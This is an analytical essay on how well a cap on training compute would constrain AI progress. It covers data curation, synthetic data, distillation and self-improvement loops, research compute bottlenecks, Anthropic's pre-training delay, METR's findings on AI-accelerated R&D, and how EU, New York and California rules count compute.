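Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a data selection contest in *DataComp-LM*. They gathered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed the model design and training recipe at five scales so that entrants could change only the data. They used the usual steps to curate the data for their own entry.

The first step is to extract the text of each page from the surrounding menus and adverts. Better extraction software raised the average score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 20.7 to about 24, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Simple rules then remove spam and other obvious junk.

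The next step is deduplication, because copies waste compute and make the model more likely to memorise passages. A program can break each paragraph into short runs of words, check them against a compact record of everything it has already processed, and drop the paragraph if most of the runs are already in the record.

Li and colleagues then used a classifier to score the remaining pages, and kept the top 10%. They trained it to tell about 200,000 examples of good text from random web pages. The good examples came from a set of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. This simple classifier, based on words and pairs of words, worked better than asking a language model whether each page was useful. The choice of examples also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when the good examples were the instructions and Reddit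 posts, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Human judgements of quality were of little help in finding the pages that improved the model.

The developer also has to choose how much of the training data comes from each source. Adding books, Wikipedia, code and scientific papers improved a model trained on poorly filtered web text by 2.2 points, but made one trained on the best-filtered web text 1.2 points worse.

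Finally, developers choose the order in which to use the data. Training usually ends with a cool-down, in which adjustments to the parameters get smaller, and developers often save their best data for it. For the cool-down of their largest model, Li and colleagues switched to a mix of 70% more strictly filtered web text and 30% mathematics.

### What happens when only the data changes

With the training recipe and compute fixed, replacing C4, an older public dataset, with the classifier's selection raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.2 to 41.0. The project's largest model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. This second comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of data, because Meta's model also differed in other ways. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result, since removing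 the ones the researchers could find did not lower the score.

Later work has improved on this dataset. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, trained more than 500 models on pages chosen for their similarity to the practice questions of standard tests. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses the internal activity of a small model to find pages suited to a chosen task. In *FLUX* (2026), Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues removed bad lines from web pages that earlier methods would have discarded whole, which left more text to choose from.

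| Comparison | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| FLUX dataset over the DataComp-LM dataset | 1.5 |
| Selection by a small model's activity over other selections | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Pages similar to test questions over strong filters | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Pages similar to test questions over no filter | 4.7 |
| Best public dataset of 2025 over that of 2019 | 12.0 |

The last row comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. These factors overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

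Gowtham and colleagues also measured the effect of each step on a small model. The model scored 41.2 after text extraction, 42.4 after rule-based filters, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after classification. However, they work for a company that builds such datasets, and part of their classifier looked for pages similar to the tests they used.

The Apple study's selection beat the DataComp-LM filter by 1.7 points on the ten tests it targeted but did 2.1 points worse on 39 other tests. When the researchers targeted those 39 tests instead, the advantage on the original ten shrank to between 0.2 and 0.7 points, depending on the pool of pages. Much of the 1.8 to 2.8 therefore comes from fitting the data to particular tests, and the general gain over a good filter is smaller.

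Better data can weaken a cap even if it improves only some skills, because a developer who wants a model for one purpose, such as attacking computer networks, has no reason to mind if it gets worse at trivia. On one test of school science questions, the Apple method matched unfiltered training that used 10.4 times the compute, but on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the figure was only 1.8 times.

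### Do the gains last in larger runs?

Most of these experiments used between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, far below a cap of 10^24, and strict filtering probably helps small models most. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, while keeping the top 30% worked best at 10^23. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that this is because a small model can store little, so the quality of its text matters more, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Filtering too hard also leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times.

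Larger runs still show a clear difference between datasets. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, or about 5×10^22 FLOP. The average score was 60.1 with Nvidia's dataset, 57.0 with DataComp-LM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the model design change the paper tested.

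*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether curating data lets a model reach a higher level of performance or only reach the same level sooner. If a developer trains a model on ordinary web text to predict ordinary web text, picking the most informative pages speeds up learning, but a model that sees every page catches up with enough training. If the developer instead wants a model that writes mathematical proofs, ordinary web text is the wrong mixture, and more of it never fully makes up for the mismatch. Choosing mathematical pages then raises the level the model can reach.

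Wang and colleagues proved this for a very simple learning system and found the same pattern in language models. When the training data already matched the target, none of five methods of optimising the mixture was clearly better than taking an equal share of every source. The five methods gave perplexities of 19.66 to 20.17, and equal shares gave 19.71.

Under a cap, data that helps a model learn faster is useful even if the advantage would disappear with more training, because the developer has to stop at a fixed number of operations. But a small model can train for so long on 10^24 FLOP that it may get close to the point where the advantage fades. The lasting gains would come from matching the data to particular skills. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that core training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024 while data kept improving, and suggests that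 progress from data may slow as the easy improvements run out.

Models don't absorb everything in the text they are trained on. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look things up in pre-training data while answering questions. On average, this raised MMLU scores as much as using 4.86 times the training compute would have, though the figure was only 2.88 for the largest model. A cap on training compute would not apply to these lookups.

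### Web text rewritten by models

A developer that runs short of good pages can have a language model rewrite ordinary ones. For example, the model might turn a rambling blog post about mortgages into a word problem about interest payments with a worked solution. The new text takes its facts from the original page but presents them in a form that is easier to learn from.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to test which ways of rewriting web pages produce better training data. They trained a new model on each rewritten version, mixed in equal parts with original web text. Models trained with pages rewritten as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers outperformed a model trained on the DataComp-LM dataset, while those trained with plain summaries or Wikipedia-style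 paraphrases did not.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about a billion parameters. The table gives average test scores for students (the models trained on the rewritten text) of two sizes.

| Student | Rewriter: 270 million | 1 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

A student model with 6.2 billion parameters learned roughly as much from text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model as from text rewritten by a model 27 times larger, but a more complicated rewriting instruction required a model with 4 billion parameters. All the scores are low because the students were trained on only 21 billion tokens.

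Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With one-third text rewritten by a model and two-thirds web text, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. This speedup probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the comparison was with unfiltered web pages, and good filtering might provide part of the same benefit. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and the advantage of rewritten text seemed to shrink as models grew.

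Rewriting takes compute as well. *DataOrchestra* (2026) measures it by adding up the inference FLOP of every model that processes the text. A rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters uses about 1.7×10^21 FLOP to write 486 billion tokens, the size of the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released, and more to read the original pages. This is a fraction of a per cent of a 10^24 FLOP training run, so a developer could easily stay under the cap even if rewriting counted towards it.

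### Distillation

A model that rewrites a web page passes on the information already in that page. Distillation instead trains a student model on results that a stronger model, the teacher, has produced.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She poured the coffee into a mug." In ordinary pre-training, the student predicts the word after "a", then adjusts its parameters to make "mug" more likely. In distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words, perhaps 55% for "cup", 30% for "mug" and 5% for "flask", and the student adjusts its parameters to match all of these probabilities. The student learns from one example that several words fit, and roughly how well, while ordinary pre-training would need many similar sentences. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student on answers the teacher writes.

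According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta later distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

The student's training run is only part of the compute needed to produce it. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 is the teacher for a student with 13 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Training the student takes 7.8×10^22 FLOP, and running the teacher over the same tokens takes about as much, 7.4×10^22. Training the teacher took 3.3×10^24, so the student's own run is only about 2% of the total. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP counted only that run, the student would be well within it, even though much of what it learned would come from a teacher whose training exceeded the cap.

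Generating training data can take a lot of compute. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for phi-4, a model it released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on nearly 10 trillion tokens, which took about 8×10^23 FLOP. That is below the main limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, but including the data generation brings the total almost exactly to the limit, without counting the compute used to train GPT-4o.

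Distillation can also be a better use of compute than reinforcement learning for a small model. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

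Two 2025 projects got similar effects from tiny datasets. For *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Google's Gemini supplied the reasoning for each question. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The fine-tuning, together with a technique that made the model reason for longer, raised the model's AIME 2024 score from about 27% to 57%. Using all 59,000 examples helped only slightly more. For *LIMO*, Yixin Ye and colleagues got comparable results from the same Qwen model with about 800 examples.

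Sixteen H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed perform roughly 1.2×10^19 FLOP in 26 minutes. That is about one eight-thousandth of the draft treaty's post-training limit, and far below the level at which the treaty would require anyone to report the run.

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. Ye and colleagues think Qwen2.5 had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and that the examples showed it how to use this knowledge in a long chain of reasoning. Qwen's developers pre-trained the model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for 32 billion parameters comes to about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. The final step took little compute, but it depended on a base model that the proposed cap would have forbidden. A new base model trained within the cap would probably gain less from the examples, but people can still download Qwen2.5.

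### Generate, filter and retrain

Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student. Ord describes how a developer can make one from the student itself. The developer runs a model for much longer than usual on each problem, keeps the correct answers, and trains a model of the same size to produce such answers without the extra time. The developer then gives the new model extra time too, so that it solves still harder problems, and repeats the process.

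The method goes back to 2017, when Thomas Anthony and colleagues published it as *expert iteration* and applied it to the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves acted as the expert, and a neural network learned to imitate the moves the search chose. The improved network then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, independently came up with a similar method.

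DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same loop that year, starting with an untrained network. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search to choose each move. Training then brought the moves it would choose without a search closer to those the search had selected, and its estimates of who was winning closer to the actual results. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. It stopped improving after about 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

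Go was an ideal case because the rules determine who has won, so every game ends with a perfect check that takes almost no computation. Ord lists several ways the loop could fail for language models: the gains might level off after a few rounds, or each round might take too long or need a larger model.

If it did work, a cap would hardly limit it. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 makes 10 million attempts at hard problems, using 10,000 tokens for each, and one attempt in ten is right. Generating the attempts takes about 7.4×10^21 FLOP, and training on the successful ones takes 2.2×10^21. The draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 45 rounds if it covered only the training, and 10 if it also covered the generation.

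### Is anyone running the loop?

In October 2025 Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen an AI company use the full loop successfully for language models, although reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on many outputs of o1. Ruiloba Portilla looked for traces of the loop in public data on models. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Developers also overtrain them, which means training them on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts some frontier models at up to 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

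An overtrained model is cheap to run, which suits a developer who wants to generate millions of solutions, and falling inference prices help too. But such a model also suits a developer with a hundred million users, so the trend does not show that anyone is running the loop. Ruiloba Portilla makes the same point and concludes only that the preconditions are in place. Models can also shrink only so far. He cites research which found that below a critical size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up all its capacity.

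DeepSeek has described one round of the loop. While building R1, it had a partly trained version generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 examples of good reasoning, and used them to fine-tune the original DeepSeek-V3 base model again. It then applied a final stage of reinforcement learning. R1 was a strong model, but DeepSeek did not repeat the cycle many times the way AlphaGo Zero's developers did.

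The most direct test from 2026 also covers a single turn. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and allowed it up to four more attempts at each one it got wrong. The study then fine-tuned the model on 616 of its own correct solutions to problems it had failed at first. On 735 other problems, the model's score rose from 50.6% to 51.8%.

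That small rise is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The trained model solved about 60 problems that the original had failed, but failed about 51 that the original had solved. Some of the new successes may also be luck. When He and colleagues trained another copy on wrong solutions, it still solved 29% of a set of problems that the original had failed, compared with 45% for the copy trained on correct ones. Choosing the examples carefully did help, since copies trained on random correct solutions, or on problems the model could already solve, ended up slightly worse than the original. But the net gain was only nine problems in 735, far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's improvement.

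Reinforcement learning does much the same thing in smaller steps, and it is better evidence that a model can improve by learning from its own checked answers. R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME without any teacher, but partly by writing longer answers. Ord's loop is meant to compress long reasoning into quick answers so that the next round can start from a higher level. Nobody has published evidence of a language model doing that over many rounds.

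### When training on model output makes models worse

Repeatedly training models on unfiltered model output can make them worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one web page in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. If a model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those pages would not learn about it, and neither would any later model trained only on the second one's output. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and errors build up from one model to the next.

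Developers can avoid much of this by keeping human text in the mixture. Kang and colleagues found no sign of degradation from rewritten web pages. But textbooks that models wrote from a few keywords produced the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, and training on them alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text. The study covered only one generation of models, so it can't show what happens after ten.

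The generate-and-filter method suits mathematics and programming because a strict check on every answer also keeps errors out. Ord suggests that developers could extend it to essays by writing many drafts, editing them heavily and keeping the most original and accurate ones. A model would have to judge the drafts, and the student models would then learn any bias in its judgments. For military strategy or persuasion, a reliable check may require months of real events, or may not exist.

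How strong the teacher model needs to be depends on what the student is supposed to learn. A 1-billion-parameter model is good enough to rewrite web pages, but the reasoning examples in *s1* came from one of the strongest models of the time. Microsoft reported that phi-4 scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and competition mathematics, partly because phi-4's developers selected and checked the training data. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so distillation is much more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

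Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, every new model would be trained with less compute than many existing models. Many of those existing models are free to download, and developers could use them as teachers for new models trained within the cap. For years, the easiest way to improve a legal model might be to train it on the outputs of an older one that was trained before the cap applied.

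## Would a cap slow the other routes as well?

Researchers find better training methods, data filters and environments by experiment, and experiments use compute. A limit on compute slows every route to better models if useful experiments have to be large, but if small ones are enough, researchers can keep improving models under a cap. They may also work more on efficiency because compute is scarce.

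Whether a cap would slow the other routes depends largely on what it covers. A cap on the compute used in a single training run lets a developer run any number of smaller experiments, and could free up chips for them. A cap on all the compute a developer may use would slow research considerably, though estimates of how much differ several-fold.

### Why experiments might be the bottleneck

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that researchers can test more ideas with more compute. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what could stop software research from speeding up dramatically once AI systems do it. He thought the strongest objection to such a speed-up was that experiments can require a lot of compute. Some take weeks or months, and extra thinking doesn't help a researcher who is waiting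 for a result.

Davidson still didn't think the objection was decisive. Researchers waste compute on experiments with subtle bugs, keep running others after the answer is clear, and could often learn more from the results they already have. More careful work would get more out of the same chips. Many improvements to prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds also need little experimental compute. One such improvement can often raise performance in a particular field more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase.

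### One training run or all compute

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, they deliver 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours. In a year, the company could train more than 3,000 models at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty without exceeding it once. A rule that only capped single runs would therefore leave it with plenty of room for research. (The draft itself would also control smaller runs and research on training methods.)

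*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two forms that a limit on all compute could take. Regulators could give each developer a budget of operations for a period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which one H100 at the same speed would use up in about 12 days. Or they could limit the hardware a developer may own and use, for example to the equivalent of five H100s.

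### What past discoveries needed

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested how strict such limits would have to be. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each one, he found the original publication, added up the compute for every model its researchers had trained, and noted the speed of their hardware. In the table, one H100 counts as about 1,000 TFLOP/s, or 1,000 trillion operations per second.

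| Innovation | Total FLOP | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9×10^18 | 23 |
| The transformer | 4×10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4×10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the transformer's arithmetic | 6.2×10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

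About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap set at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers don't have to train a whole model to check them. Some of these need many chips at once, though, so a limit on hardware can block work that a limit on operations would allow. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

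Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total used per project grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks limits at that level may start to slow progress. But these totals cover whole projects, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP on single runs would still allow a team to divide that amount into 20 experiments of 5×10^22 each.

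The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, so it understates how much compute researchers used. It also omits secret methods, all post-training work, and much of the later work showing that the ideas still worked in larger models. But many of the innovations counted as blocked might have appeared anyway, because researchers with little compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner.

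Barnett counts every innovation equally, although some mattered far more than others. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the transformer and a better ratio of data to parameters. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips from 2016, so even a very strict cap would have allowed their experiments. They could have underrated the transformer, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. This problem is smaller under a cap, because a method only has to work in runs up to the legal limit, and researchers are allowed to test it at that size.

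### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1 for compute and researchers, a laboratory that loses compute can make up much of the loss with more or better researchers. If it is 0, the laboratory can't make up any of it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one set of assumptions and −0.10 with another. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

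The two results differ because they define a unit of research compute differently. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much of it per researcher. This strong shift towards the cheaper input implies an elasticity of about 2.58. Now suppose the company's frontier models have also become six times larger, and researchers learn mainly from experiments close to that size. Each researcher then runs as many useful experiments as before. Each experiment costs three times as much relative to wages, but the company hasn't replaced any experiments with researchers, so the elasticity is 0.

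Neither estimate is firm. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. The estimate based on frontier experiments assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The analysis also uses only 27 observations, many with estimated wages.

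The effect of a limit on all compute depends heavily on the elasticity. If a laboratory loses 90% of its research compute and keeps all its staff, and the two contributed equally before the cut, research continues at about 46% of its former speed with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of 0 and frontier models of the same size, research slows to 10% of its former speed.

A cap on single runs has a different effect, because it makes frontier models smaller. Suppose a company used 10^26 FLOP a year to train its frontier model and a third of that for research. Its research compute was enough for only a third of one full-size experiment. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same research compute would be enough for 33 experiments at the largest size allowed, and the compute no longer needed for the frontier model would be enough for another 100. If researchers need experiments close to frontier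 scale, the cap could speed up their work on the models they may still train.

### If all compute stopped growing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how a complete halt in compute growth would affect AI development. One milestone in its model is the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a run with parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, companies reach that point in 2030. If training compute and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, they reach it in 2039, so three years of progress take twelve.

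In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort by a factor of 2.5, an assumption informed by interviews and surveys. A hundred times as much coding labour only doubles it. About 70% of the growth in research effort therefore comes from compute. When compute stops growing, companies keep the chips they have, so research slows gradually and averages about half its usual speed over the twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which removes roughly half of progress. The other half comes from research, which at half speed leaves about a quarter of the normal pace. By the same arithmetic, a cap that stopped only the growth of training runs would halve the pace, and the three years of progress would take about six.

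The delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops at the start of 2029, the milestone moves only about a year, to March 2031, because most of the necessary research has already happened. The group's forecasts have also moved since that run. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027. If that is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come late in the process and would probably delay the milestone by much less than nine years.

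### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

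Most of the gap between nine years and three days arises because the halt lasts twelve years and Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks. But the halt also holds back more progress for its length. It holds back nine years of progress out of twelve, or 75%, while Anthropic's delay holds back two to three days out of 42, or about 6%. Both figures come from the same group's modelling but use different forecasts and milestones, so the comparison is rough.

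A halt in compute growth slows experiments as well as training, and the loss builds up every year. By contrast, Anthropic postponed one run and kept looking for better methods. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14 to 30% more out of each operation. Meanwhile, the company can improve its existing models through post-training and use them for research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a similar point about waiting periods for new models, since researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly behind.

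The estimate assumes the announced dates are accurate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pre-training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Even a real delay is a weak test of a permanent cap, which would prevent the large run altogether. But it does show that a pause in pre-training achieves little when the rest of the research continues.

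### When AI systems do the research

AI models now speed up the search for better methods, and running them does not count towards a cap on training compute. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 11-week investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

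If AI keeps accelerating research in this way, a fixed cap will lose its effect sooner. Suppose effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year, with better methods contributing a factor of 3 and more training compute a factor of 5. Doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale squares the total, to 225-fold a year. If training compute still contributes a factor of 5, methods must contribute a factor of 45. After about 15 months, a run of 10^22 FLOP would then match a 10^24 FLOP run from the starting year. METR would not rule out a speed-up of only 1.3, in which case methods would contribute a factor of about 7 and the smaller run would take about two and a half years to catch up. Both estimates assume that Anthropic's gains carry over to much smaller runs, which nobody has shown.

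The evidence from Anthropic has gaps. The company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers go faster. METR's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

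Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Employees put the gain at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

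METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Because Anthropic can buy more chips, its lack of a bottleneck is poor evidence about the effect of a limit on all compute. It is good evidence about a cap on training runs, since that would leave those chips available for research.

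Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more compute for experiments probably explains much of the speed-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes research 46% faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. On that basis, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, and concludes that regulators should limit research compute. Tadepalli relies more on Anthropic's incentives than on figures for its experiments, but does identify a gap in METR's finding, which rules out faster growth only in training compute.

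By this formula, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow research by humans to about 35% of its former speed. If AI systems did all the research, the same chips would have to run both the researchers and their experiments, so cutting all the chips to a tenth would cut both inputs, and therefore research speed, to a tenth. Automation therefore makes a limit on all compute more powerful, even though it weakens a cap on training runs.

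Better methods could offset some of that limit, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. Davidson thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all the research. Efficiency would then rise about 10,000-fold in one year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would do the work of a 10^28 run. Whether this could happen on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If it is above 1, and new ideas do not become too hard to find, progress can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments holds back progress, and extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for a further loss from parallel researchers partly duplicating each other's work. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour alone can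 never raise research effort more than 15-fold.

Anthropic had not reached full automation by October 2026. Its researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, so human labour still limited how fast they could work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

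## Could the count be widened to include what it now misses?

Regulators could count much of the compute that a narrow training cap misses. The EU already counts post-training and most of the compute used to generate private training data. The compute used to train a teacher model is harder to count, because one teacher can help train many student models. Inference is harder still, because users decide how long to run a model after it has been trained. Even a complete total would be only a rough guide to what a model can do.

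### What existing laws count

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out what compute counts toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. As a general rule, the Commission expects providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data that isn't public. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer who starts from an existing model's weights has to include the compute that produced them.

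The Commission's count excludes compute used to train teacher and reward models, test the finished model, and run experiments that only inform the researchers. It also excludes compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. Customers' use of the model is excluded because the AI Act refers only to activities before deployment.

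New York's amended RAISE Act has a shorter definition. The State Senate text counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A note by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes this wording as nearly identical to California's, and Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers* summarises the Californian rule in the same way.

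| Use of compute | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | New York and California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | No | Not mentioned |

A court might decide that training a reward model is part of reinforcement learning, but the state definitions don't settle it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap on inference in the UK's emerging rules and in the 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force.

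The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also treated models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models, even if their own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. The legislature dropped that clause in the March 2026 amendments, according to Cooley.

Lawyers differ on how to read the EU's rule on distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. The annex, however, lists the original model's training among the things providers need not include.

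### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer builds a new model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Training it takes 8×10^23 FLOP. A larger teacher model uses 3×10^23 FLOP to write private training data for it, and generating the new model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks takes 2×10^23 FLOP. Training a reward model takes 10^22 FLOP. The teacher itself took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, before the cap existed.

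| Rule | What it adds up | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | The student's training | 8×10^23 |
| New York and California | Training and attempts | 10^24 |
| EU | Training, attempts and private synthetic data | 1.3×10^24 |
| Everything | All of these, the reward model and the teacher | 2.13×10^25 |

The second row assumes that computing "for" reinforcement learning includes the attempts, which seems the natural reading. The same model is 20% under the cap, exactly at it, 30% over it or 21 times over it, depending on what is counted. Counting the reward model makes almost no difference, since everything except the teacher comes to 1.31×10^24.

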